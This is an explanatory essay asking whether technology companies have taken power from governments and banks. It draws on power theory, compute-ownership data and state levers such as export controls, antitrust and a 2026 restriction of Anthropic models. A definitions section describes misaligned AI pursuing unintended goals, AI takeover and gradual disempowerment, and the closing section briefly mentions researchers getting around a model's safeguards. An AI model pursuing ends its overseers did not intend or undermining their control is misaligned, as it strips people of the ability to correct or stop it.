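# Have technology companies displaced governments and banks as the holders of power, and can people keep control of technology?

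## The claim and what it means to hold power

The succession claim is the argument that power over society has passed from chiefs to governments, from governments to banks and other financial institutions, and from those to technology companies. Some people who accept it add a further step, in which advanced technology takes power from people altogether. The full chain has no obvious single author. Various writers have defended one link or another, and they do not all mean the same thing by power, so it helps to write the argument out before asking whether it is true. It has four premises:

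1. In every age, one kind of holder has more power over society than any other.
2. A new kind of holder rises by gaining control of something that everyone else needs, the old holder included.
3. Technology companies now control what everyone else needs.
4. The technology itself may come to control it next.

Most of the argument rests on the second premise. A government that cannot pay its soldiers without a loan has to consider what its bankers want. A bank that cannot clear a payment without another company's data centers depends on that company in much the same way. If this has happened several times, it starts to look like a law of history. That makes the fourth premise seem plausible, because control of the needed thing has moved before and could move again, this time to something that is not a person or a group of people.

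Walter Wriston, who had run the American bank Citicorp, defended the step from governments to finance. In *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, he argued that "power changes hands" when a global electronic market of private currency traders replaces national currencies under central banks. The political scientist Ian Bremmer comes closest to a standard statement of the step from governments to technology companies. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, which summarizes his 2021 article, he wrote that a handful of very large technology companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, offers a version of the third premise for AI. A few companies dominate the advanced chips, computing capacity and underlying models, which gives them what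 the essay calls infrastructural power. But the essay also explains export controls and bans on foreign platforms as states' attempts to confront that power, so it does not describe states as having given up.

In *Techno-Feudalism Is Taking Over*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2021) describes a different transfer of power, in which capitalism gives way to something more like feudalism. He argues that the extraction of value has moved from markets to platforms such as Facebook and Amazon, which operate like private estates. But he also says that money from central banks, rather than private profit, has driven the world economy since the financial crisis of 2008. Central banks are public bodies, so on his account an arm of the state grew more important while the platforms rose. This does not fit a simple shift of power from governments to banks to technology companies.

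### Toffler's version

The best-known earlier form of the argument is *Powershift* (1990), by the American futurist Alvin Toffler. In a previous book, Toffler had divided history into three waves of change, built on farming, industry and knowledge. In *Powershift*, he linked each wave to a kind of power: force in agrarian societies, wealth in industrial ones, and knowledge in the information societies then taking shape. Spinuzzi (2010) highlights an example from retail in his review of the book. Manufacturers once controlled the information that reached both shops and shoppers. Control passed to retailers when the barcode let them quickly analyse large amounts of data on how goods sold and how shelf space and placement affected sales.

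Spinuzzi notes that Toffler treated force, wealth and knowledge as additive sources of power. Force remained in use as first wealth and then knowledge were added to it. Publishers Weekly's review of *Powershift* reduced the book to the idea that knowledge, and not violence or money, is the essence of power in the information age, which could be read as saying that knowledge has replaced the other two. For Toffler, the change is in how the three combine. In a passage that appears in The Marginalian's *Powershift* (2012), he described knowledge as having once been an accessory to money and muscle and as now being the most important ingredient of both. With better information, an army needs less force and a firm needs less capital. This is presumably what Toffler meant when he wrote in *Powershift* that a powershift transforms power as well as transferring it.

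Current versions of the succession claim also differ from Toffler's account in that they describe power gathering in a few companies. Toffler called knowledge the most democratic source of power, because it is not finite and many people can use the same piece of it at once, and he expected specialists' knowledge to slip out to employees and ordinary citizens. Part of the explanation for the difference may be that those companies also control physical resources such as data centers, and two people cannot both use all of the same data center at once.

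### What it means to hold power

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the definition that most later writers start from. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual route does have power over them. Dahl put a number on the difference:

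M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If the threat doesn't change the student's chance of reading the book, the professor's power is zero.

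Dahl distinguished the amount of power an actor has from the base of that power, meaning the resources the actor can draw on. A company's revenue and its stock of chips are both part of its base, but neither amounts to power until somebody acts differently because of it. Comparing a company's market value with a country's national income therefore doesn't measure their relative power.

Dahl also doubted that one can always rank the powerful. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought one could not say who had more power without treating the two kinds of response as comparable. This is a difficulty for the first premise, which requires a ranking of chiefs, kings, bankers and software executives across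 whole societies and centuries. A bank may be able to raise a government's cost of borrowing, and an AI company may be able to withdraw a model from the government's use, but it is not clear that these powers can be measured on a common scale. It is easier to answer the narrower question of who prevails over whom on a given matter.

Other theorists thought that looking at who prevails misses too much. The sociologist Steven Lukes sorted their objections into successive views of power. Lukes (2012) describes agenda power, an idea from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, as "deciding what gets decided". For example, a committee chair can defeat a proposal without an argument by never putting it to a vote. Lukes added that the powerful may also shape what other people want, so that no grievance forms. One of his examples, from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is women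 in India who depend heavily on men and often face violence at home, yet may regard their situation as normal and not feel wronged.

Lukes grants that this last kind of power is hard to detect. If nobody objects, an observer has to decide whether people are content or whether someone has made them so. He cites the anthropologist James Scott, who found that slaves, serfs and prisoners often only acted content and voiced their dissent out of their masters' sight. Lukes also describes Michel Foucault's view that power works through people and forms their character without needing a group to wield it. If Foucault was right, "who holds power now?" may be the wrong question for much of social life.

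Scholars disagree about how much of this Dahl's definition leaves out. Baldwin argues that the quarrel between Dahl and his critics had little to do with the concept of power in Dahl's 1957 article, and that Bachrach and Baratz never cite the article. The definition does seem to cover control of an agenda, since a chair who keeps a proposal off it changes what the committee would otherwise have done.

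Structural power comes from controlling something that others cannot do without. The term comes from Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes her definition of it as the power to shape the structures within which states, companies and professional people have to operate, and so "to decide how things shall be done". In one of her examples, the United States had shaped how traders buy and sell wheat, including the use of futures contracts, and even the Soviet Union followed these practices when it needed grain, without any American official having to threaten anyone.

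Strange named four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit, and knowledge, beliefs and ideas. The actors in the succession claim match these sources, since governments provide security, banks provide credit, and technology companies control a good deal of knowledge and, increasingly, of production. But Strange did not put the sources in historical order. *Strangely Inspired*, a recent article that argues for reviving her framework in modified form, stresses that she understood them as interacting and cutting across one another. All four operate at any given time, and the same actor can have some control over several.

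The sociologist Michael Mann reached a similar view by studying history. His four sources of social power are ideological, economic, military and political. University of Sussex's *6 Sources of power*, a set of notes on Mann's model, gives religious institutions as an example of the ideological kind and modern corporations as an example of the economic kind. Military power is organized violence, such as an army's. Political power is control of the state, as when a ministry collects taxes. Mann is unusual in separating military from political power, and the distinction is useful here because a chartered company with its own army can have military power without being a state. Who Rules America, a website by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, explains that Mann thought holders can turn any one kind of power into another and that none of the four is ultimately primary. If Mann is right, there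 is reason to doubt the first premise, at least as a rule for all of history, though one source can still dominate for a period.

### Displacement, layering and merger

Even if technology companies have gained a great deal of power, governments and banks may not have lost theirs. In displacement, a new holder takes over what an older one could do, and the older one must give way, whereas in layering the older holders keep their power when a new one arrives. The succession claim is a claim of displacement. Toffler's additive scheme is closer to layering.

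The survival of an old institution does not settle which of these has happened, because an institution can keep its building and ceremonies long after others have taken over its decisions. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* opens with the British House of Lords, which began to take shape in the thirteenth century and by the early nineteenth was a hereditary chamber at the center of British politics. The Lords still sits, but since 1911 it has only been able to delay most bills that the elected House of Commons wants to pass.

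Old and new holders of power may also merge, becoming so entangled that it makes little sense to ask which has more power. In the 1960s, *Government and the Corporations*, a review in The New Republic of John Kenneth Galbraith's *The New Industrial State*, concluded that if Galbraith was right, economic and political power had already fused under faceless managers in the largest corporations and the public bureaucracy. In 2021, Bremmer sketched the displacement of governments by technology companies as one of several possible futures. By 2025, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he was more worried about a fusion of the two. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government while still controlling his own companies. In Mann's terms, economic power had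 turned into political power. The word "fusion" leaves open whether the company had captured the state or the state had lent a businessman some authority that it could take back.

### Three tests

The definitions suggest three questions to ask about any case. One is who gives way in open conflict. Dahl understood power this way, as did the German sociologist Max Weber, whom *Who Rules America* quotes as defining power as the chance to realize one's own will even against resistance. The evidence is relatively easy to read, since one side either backs down or does not. But open conflicts are a skewed sample. A company that expects to lose to a regulator may quietly change its plans, and a government that expects to lose to a company may never bring the case, so neither concession shows up in the record.

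Another question is who can do without whom, which is a test of structural power. The answer depends on the time allowed and the price of switching. A ministry might be unable to replace its cloud provider this month but able to do so in five years. The dependence also usually runs both ways, because the provider needs electricity, enforceable contracts and someone to keep intruders out of its buildings.

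The third is who sets the rules, including the rules that apply by default because no one has written any others. The signature on a law is poor evidence of who set its rules. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces policies that the top officials obey at once. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had suggested every one of them beforehand. Likewise, one would want to know who drafted a law on AI and which proposals never reached a vote.

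A government could win every lawsuit against a company and still be unable to run its tax office without that company's software. Mixed results like that would point to layering. If technology companies had displaced governments, we would expect them to come out ahead on all three tests, in many cases, and against governments that were really trying. The tests are poor at detecting whether companies shape what people want, which may be the kind of power people most often suspect in companies that run search engines, news feeds and chatbots.

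### Terms for the fourth premise

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Compute means the chips and data centers they use to train and run their models. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, for example by writing and running its own programs or handing parts of the job to other agents.

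An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. The word does not imply malice or consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, a harmless error in a game. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) states that frontier AI companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, even as they delegate a growing share of their own research to AI agents.

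Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop important AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes, would be active. Gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, would be mostly passive.

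Dahl's definition does not cover this, because he limited power to relations among people. He did so for a practical reason, which was that those relations gave him enough to study, so the definition could in principle be extended to AI agents. One can ask whether people succeed when they try to stop a system, whether they can do without it, and who sets its goals.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose defining control from the human side, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. People could likewise lose control of what they care about through disruption by AI, without any AI system gaining control of anything. They also insist that control is always relative to someone. The executives of a frontier AI company might direct their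 AI agents perfectly well while the public, or the government, had no means of correcting either the agents or the executives. Most people would then have lost control, even though power would still be in human hands.

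## The case that technology companies now hold the most power

Large companies have influenced governments for centuries, so anyone who thinks that technology companies now hold the most power has to explain how they differ. Bremmer argued in 2021 that they control a space of their own. Earlier corporate giants, from the East India Company to J. P. Morgan, worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed in charge at least in name. The largest technology companies created much of digital space and design its rules, which Bremmer called a form of sovereignty. Eurasia Group, the consultancy he founded, defined a technopolar order in *Technopolarity* (2023) as one in which sovereignty depends on control over data, algorithms and servers rather than territory and military might.

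Control of digital space also gives companies leverage outside it. In a passage in Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?*, Bremmer points out that in many democracies a following on Facebook or Twitter brings politicians the money and support they need to win office.

Bremmer's main example is how technology companies responded to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, as did PayPal, Stripe and Shopify, which handle payments and online shops. Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No court or agency ordered any of this. Bremmer contrasts the companies with Congress and the courts, which he calls powerless. That is an overstatement, since Congress met again the same night to certify the election, and prosecutors later charged more than 1,500 people. But the companies acted within days and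 needed nobody's permission, and a sitting president could not make them reverse their decisions.

In 2021 Bremmer considered the contest between technology companies and governments undecided. He described three possible futures, which correspond roughly to three attitudes he saw among the companies. Globalist companies want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere. If they prevail, they replace governments as the main sovereigns of a single worldwide digital order. Nationalist companies serve the interests of their home states and would do well in a technological cold war, which governments would win by retaking control of a fragmented cyberspace. Techno-utopian founders want to take over the responsibilities of governments, and in the future that suits them the dominance of states ends altogether.

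### Dependence on company infrastructure

Bremmer's argument is stronger because governments, too, work in digital space. They rent computing and storage from cloud companies, and they rely on private firms for satellites, such as SpaceX's Starlink in Ukraine, and for the software that protects their networks. Even in security, where one would expect states to be strongest, companies sometimes detect threats that intelligence agencies miss. Bremmer's example is the Russian intrusion into American government agencies in 2020, which he says Microsoft discovered before the National Security Agency did. The security firm FireEye actually raised the alarm, after finding the intruders in its own network, but this hardly changes his point, since FireEye was also a private company.

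Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, observes that prominent scholars have described technology companies as "new governors" and that these companies have become central assets for governments. The two are probably connected, because a government that wants to use a company against its rivals has a reason not to weaken it.

### Who owns the compute and makes the models

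AI has strengthened the case, because few organizations have the means to build it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in a large dataset of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% by 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The real shift may be larger, because companies are less likely than public owners to publish details of their machines.

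Most of the private share belongs to a handful of firms. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined holdings of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

Companies have an even larger lead in building AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies made 87 on their own and universities made one. Most of the other seven were collaborations between the two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95. The list is hand-picked, not a complete count, but a gap of 87 to one is too wide for the selection to explain. The gap also suggests that the experts work mostly at companies, since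 building such a model takes a team of specialists. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, so a regulator who wants to check what a company says about its model may have to rely on people who work there.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using, rather than how much they owned, at the end of 2025. Measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total is about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

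OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Varoufakis (2026) argues in *Can we escape AI slavery?* that any company with serious ambitions in AI needs the big cloud companies' infrastructure, which gives the cloud companies great influence over the pace, cost and direction of AI. The cloud companies depend in turn on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes almost every leading AI chip. So the third premise of the succession claim, that technology companies control what everyone else needs, seems right for AI. But that control is divided among companies that need one another and often compete.

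Governments can rent the same machines, so the fall in public ownership is less dramatic than it sounds. But when chips are scarce, the owners decide who gets them first, unless governments are willing to use their legal powers to take back that decision.

### Platform power

Dependence on infrastructure does not fully explain why elected politicians hesitate to regulate companies that many of them criticize. Political scientists traditionally attribute such hesitation to lobbying and campaign money, or to the fear that a company will take its investment and jobs elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, think neither explains politicians' hesitation to regulate the largest platforms. American internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in 2017, three times as much as in 2009 but not a huge sum for firms of their size. Google and Facebook employ relatively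 few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own platforms because of an unwelcome law.

Culpepper and Thelen's explanation is platform power, the political influence that a company gains from the tacit allegiance of its users. A platform grows until many people rely on it every day. A politician then considers a law that would make the service slower or more expensive, imagines how those people would react, and drops the idea. The company may not have to do anything. This is close to agenda power, except that the users keep the proposal off the agenda, usually without knowing it.

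Households depend on their electricity company at least as much as on Amazon, but that dependence makes them want the state to control the company, because they worry that a monopoly will raise their bills. Amazon's customers are more likely to worry that the state will spoil a service they like.

One could object that this is just popularity. If voters want cheap deliveries and politicians leave Amazon alone, then democracy seems to be working, and by Dahl's definition the voters hold the power, because they changed what the politicians do. Culpepper and Thelen accept that the platforms mostly fail the usual test for business power, which is whether a company gets its way against public opposition. I think the objection is weaker when a company organizes the public reaction itself.

 

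Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, an interview with Thelen, covers two attempts by technology companies to enlist their users in political fights. Google used its own services to turn Australians against a law that would make it pay for news, and Uber appealed to its users over a California measure on drivers' rights. Australia's parliament passed its law anyway in 2021. California's voters sided with Uber in 2020, but Uber and its allies spent around $200 million on the campaign, so it is hard to tell how much users' loyalty contributed.

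Platforms can also lose power without any campaign against them. Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between users and a company to break when their interests visibly diverge, or when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. For example, the public became much more willing to see Facebook regulated when its effect on elections and its handling of private data became political issues.

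### Laws that arrive late

Platform power is greatest when a company has grown large before any rules exist, because by then a new law threatens a service people already use. Culpepper and Thelen note that many of today's dominant platforms grew large before regulators acted. Bremmer expects the same with AI, and thinks rules written for today's models would be out of date before they took effect. He also argued that the European Union's digital laws and the American antitrust suits had not changed who writes the rules of the digital world.

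*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, describes AI as shifting economic and, increasingly, political power away from governments. Its evidence includes the release of ever more powerful products with minimal oversight, and antitrust and intellectual property cases in which the companies' lawyers badly outmatched the government's. But it also reports that states outside the European Union have avoided new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. A government that was merely slow could hire more experts or write broader laws, but these governments have chosen to hold back because of their rivals. The companies benefit from this competition between states without having overpowered any of them.

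Given this mismatch, Eurasia Group argued that regulating AI effectively will require giving the major technology firms a formal role in making the rules, alongside governments. If governments agreed, the companies' influence over the rules would become closer to official authority.

### Cloud capital and the feudal comparison

Varoufakis's theory of a new feudalism goes further than Bremmer's thesis because it concerns the economic system itself. In *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, Varoufakis (2026) bases the theory on what he calls cloud capital, networked machines that produce nothing for sale but let their owners extract rent by dealing directly with people, outside any real market. Rent here is income from controlling access to something, such as land, while profit comes from producing and selling goods. In WIRED's interview *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism*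 (2024), he said that profit drives capitalism, while rent drove feudalism.

In the fuller text of his 2026 essay, on ZNetwork, Varoufakis explains the mechanism using the example of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Alexa learns what its owner likes from his requests, so its suggestions improve and he comes to trust them. Alexa then steers him toward a particular product and offers to order it. When he accepts, Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price of something it had no part in making. Varoufakis calls this cut "cloud rent". He says Amazon's site is not a market, because buyers and sellers can meet there only if an algorithm matches them, and he compares it to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Sellers also find it hard to leave such platforms. He argues that a business that gets even 10% of its revenue through Google may find it too expensive to switch.

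If this theory is right, the older holders of power that lose out are mostly manufacturers and shops. The theory does not by itself show that governments have lost power.

The best-known objection comes from the writer Evgeny Morozov, who accepts that the companies are powerful but thinks they are ordinary capitalists. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, he asks why a landlord living off rent would spend so much on production. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its research and development spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov argues that Google invests heavily to make a product, search results, and can be treated as a normal capitalist firm without much difficulty. He adds that feudal language suggests weak states, which may fit some European and Latin American countries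 but not the United States, whose military and security spending helped build the technology industry.

In his reply, Varoufakis concedes that the companies' wealth comes from gigantic investments rather than idle ownership, and says he never meant that history was running backward. But he insists that search results are not commodities, because Google does not sell them. Morozov could answer that Google sells advertising, and that free search results attract an audience for it just as free programs do for a television station. Varoufakis anticipates this objection by arguing that a television station, unlike Google, cannot hold a separate two-way exchange with each viewer and learn how to change what that viewer wants.

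The economist Cédric Durand, whose version of the theory was Morozov's main target, defended it in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* and answered a further attack in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025). Much of the disagreement is about what counts as capitalism, and the answer doesn't change who has power over whom. How far these machines change what people buy matters more, and the Alexa example illustrates that effect without measuring it. Morozov's point about the American state is more of a problem for the succession claim, because a state that helped to create the companies may still have power over them.

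### Are technology companies richer than countries?

Popular versions of the case often start with money. An essay on Common Dreams repeats a comparison from 2021, when Apple's market value was $2.2 trillion. Only seven countries had a larger gross domestic product (GDP), so Apple was supposedly "richer than 96% of the world".

The comparison mixes two kinds of quantity. Market value is a stock, the price of all a company's shares at one moment, and it reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in a year. Suppose a company will earn $10 billion a year forever and investors want a 5% return. Its market value is then:

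$10 billion ÷ 0.05 = $200 billion

Comparing market value with GDP treats a company worth $200 billion as the equal of a country with a GDP of $200 billion, even if the country produces twenty times the company's profit every year. The result also depends on the period over which GDP is measured. American GDP in 2021 was about $23 trillion, or a little under $2 trillion a month. If statisticians reported GDP by the month, Apple would have looked richer than every country in the world.

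A fair comparison uses value added, which is what GDP adds up across an economy. It is the value of a company's sales minus what the company paid other firms for parts and services. Apple reported sales of $365.8 billion for the year to September 2021, but that figure includes the value of chips and screens that its suppliers made. Its cost of sales, most of which went to suppliers, was $213.0 billion. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough estimate of Apple's value added:

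$365.8 billion − $213.0 billion = $152.8 billion

This is approximate, because some of the remainder went to outside firms such as advertisers, and some of the cost of sales paid for Apple's own staff and equipment. But Apple's value added must have been at least about $120 billion, the sum of its operating profit and depreciation. An estimate of $150 billion is about 7% of the market value in the headline. It would rank Apple around sixtieth instead of eighth, close to Morocco, whose GDP was roughly $140 billion that year.

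Annual investment is a better measure of these companies' size. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about as much as the United States spent on its military in 2024. The two figures can be compared because both measure yearly spending, although a single government directs the military budget and the AI spending is divided among many competing companies.

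## The case that governments still have the last word

Companies exist because governments let them. A company can own a data center because courts protect its title, and its shareholders don't have to pay its debts because legislatures exempted them. Bremmer conceded in 2021 that corporations are "state creations" and that their takeover of government roles was partly a policy choice.

Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer that every corporation and bank depends on rules that governments make and enforce. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the central passage of his reply. For example, Walt argued, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the only reason American platforms rarely face lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress could repeal it. States also control the legitimate use of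 force, and when they go to war, citizens in nearly every country are willing to fight. A technology company can't conscript, tax or imprison people.

Walt added that in an emergency people turn to the government, not to Tim Cook of Apple or Sergey Brin of Google. This part of his argument is less convincing now, because when Russia invaded Ukraine three months later, Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. But Musk could provide only internet access to an army that Ukraine's government had to supply. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* similarly argued that Facebook resembles a state but doesn't perform a state's core functions, such as building roads and paying pensions.

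Digital space also depends on servers that stand on some country's land and on employees and executives who can be arrested. French police detained Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. The next month, Telegram announced that it would hand over the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules in response to valid legal requests. Selling in many countries adds to this exposure. In the Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force*, the foreign policy analyst Craig Kafura observed that transnational companies are "beholden to multiple governments".

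In Dahl's terms, law and territory are only a base of power, so the case depends on whether governments actually use them.

### How private networks become state weapons

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a company's success can add to a government's power. Networks tend to grow around hubs because people join the network that others already use, which makes it more useful and attracts still more people. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic and nobody can easily leave. Companies usually build hubs for efficiency or to gain a monopoly, but a government with authority over a hub can then use it against other countries.

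Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing this. In the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else, the government collects information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts an adversary off from the hub. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, has been used in both ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records of money transfers. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks under sanctions.

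A government needs legal or physical control of the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. For this reason, Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that the United States could watch internet traffic but could not cut other countries off from it. American law let officials demand data from internet companies, but not order them to exclude another state.

Some of the bankers and telecoms executives who built these networks were libertarian-minded and wanted systems beyond political oversight, according to *Weaponized Plumbing*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of a later book by Farrell and Newman. Citibank, which Wriston ran, was among the banks that hoped for borderless payments. But the clearing system that the banks set up helped turn the dollar into a tool for American sanctions.

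Only a few governments can do this. Farrell and Newman list the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China. These governments can also use such levers against one another. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell describes how the United States eased some of its own threats in 2025 because China controlled the supply of rare earths, which American industry needs. Washington was defeated by another government in that case, not by a technology company.

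### The levers

Walt's example of an export control was the US government's block on chip sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, which lost its supply of advanced chips in 2020. Most of the chips came from TSMC in Taiwan. The rule applied to TSMC because its factories used American equipment.

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this, and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to supply any foreign data center that they know will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or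 other countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia's H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule's limit is low, since OpenAI uses more than two thousand times that many chips. The rule also binds foreign data center operators that had no part in importing the chips. It requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. That exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

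The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau responsible for it used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed it. Companies may therefore be able to challenge parts of the rule in court.

Antitrust law lets a government break up a company, but American governments seldom manage it. Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, counts two major cases, Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the Justice Department asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some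 search data with competitors. The suit had taken almost five years, which is slow enough to make antitrust law a weak check on this industry. By then AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, which was one of the judge's reasons for the decision.

Governments can act faster through procurement. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. A company might change the model it sells to everyone to keep the government as a customer. But $200 million is little compared with what these companies spend on computing, and a company willing to lose the contract can refuse the terms.

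Governments can also become part owners. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company under earlier programs. Two weeks before, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, but the executive kept his job. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives it little formal control unless it moves much closer to nationalizing the company. Ownership could even make it a weaker regulator, since it now gains when Intel's shares rise.

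Even a small public body can stop a very large company from building a data center. South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for a new one in August 2024, partly because the electricity grid lacked capacity. Data centers were already using about a fifth of Ireland's electricity. Google could still build in another country, though, and many countries want the investment.

Emergency powers let a president act without waiting for Congress. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, requiring developers of very powerful AI models to report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025. In 2020, he had tried to ban TikTok, a video app with a Chinese owner, under another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but judges blocked the ban because the act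 protects the exchange of information. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions the same act as a possible basis for controls on AI models.

### Controls on the models themselves

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export control law on models instead of chips. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos, for cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie.

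Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models it covered. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. It complied even though it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied to the whole industry.

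It did so even though the law was unclear. Reddie points out that export controls assume something crosses a border, but Anthropic's models stayed on servers in the United States and were only accessed from abroad. The government could treat access by a foreign national as a "deemed export", which covers sharing controlled technology with a foreigner even inside the country, but whether this includes using an AI model is open to dispute. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought American officials lacked the authority to make internet companies cut off other countries. In 2026, officials claimed something close to that authority under an existing law, and Anthropic obeyed before any court had ruled on the claim.

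The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing capacity for testing and research. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

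Jagannathan takes the quick retreat as evidence that governments won't hurt their own leading companies for long. The ban did last less than three weeks, and the cost to American business was probably one reason. But Anthropic made the larger concessions. Their size is hard to judge, because the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have agreed to some of them anyway.

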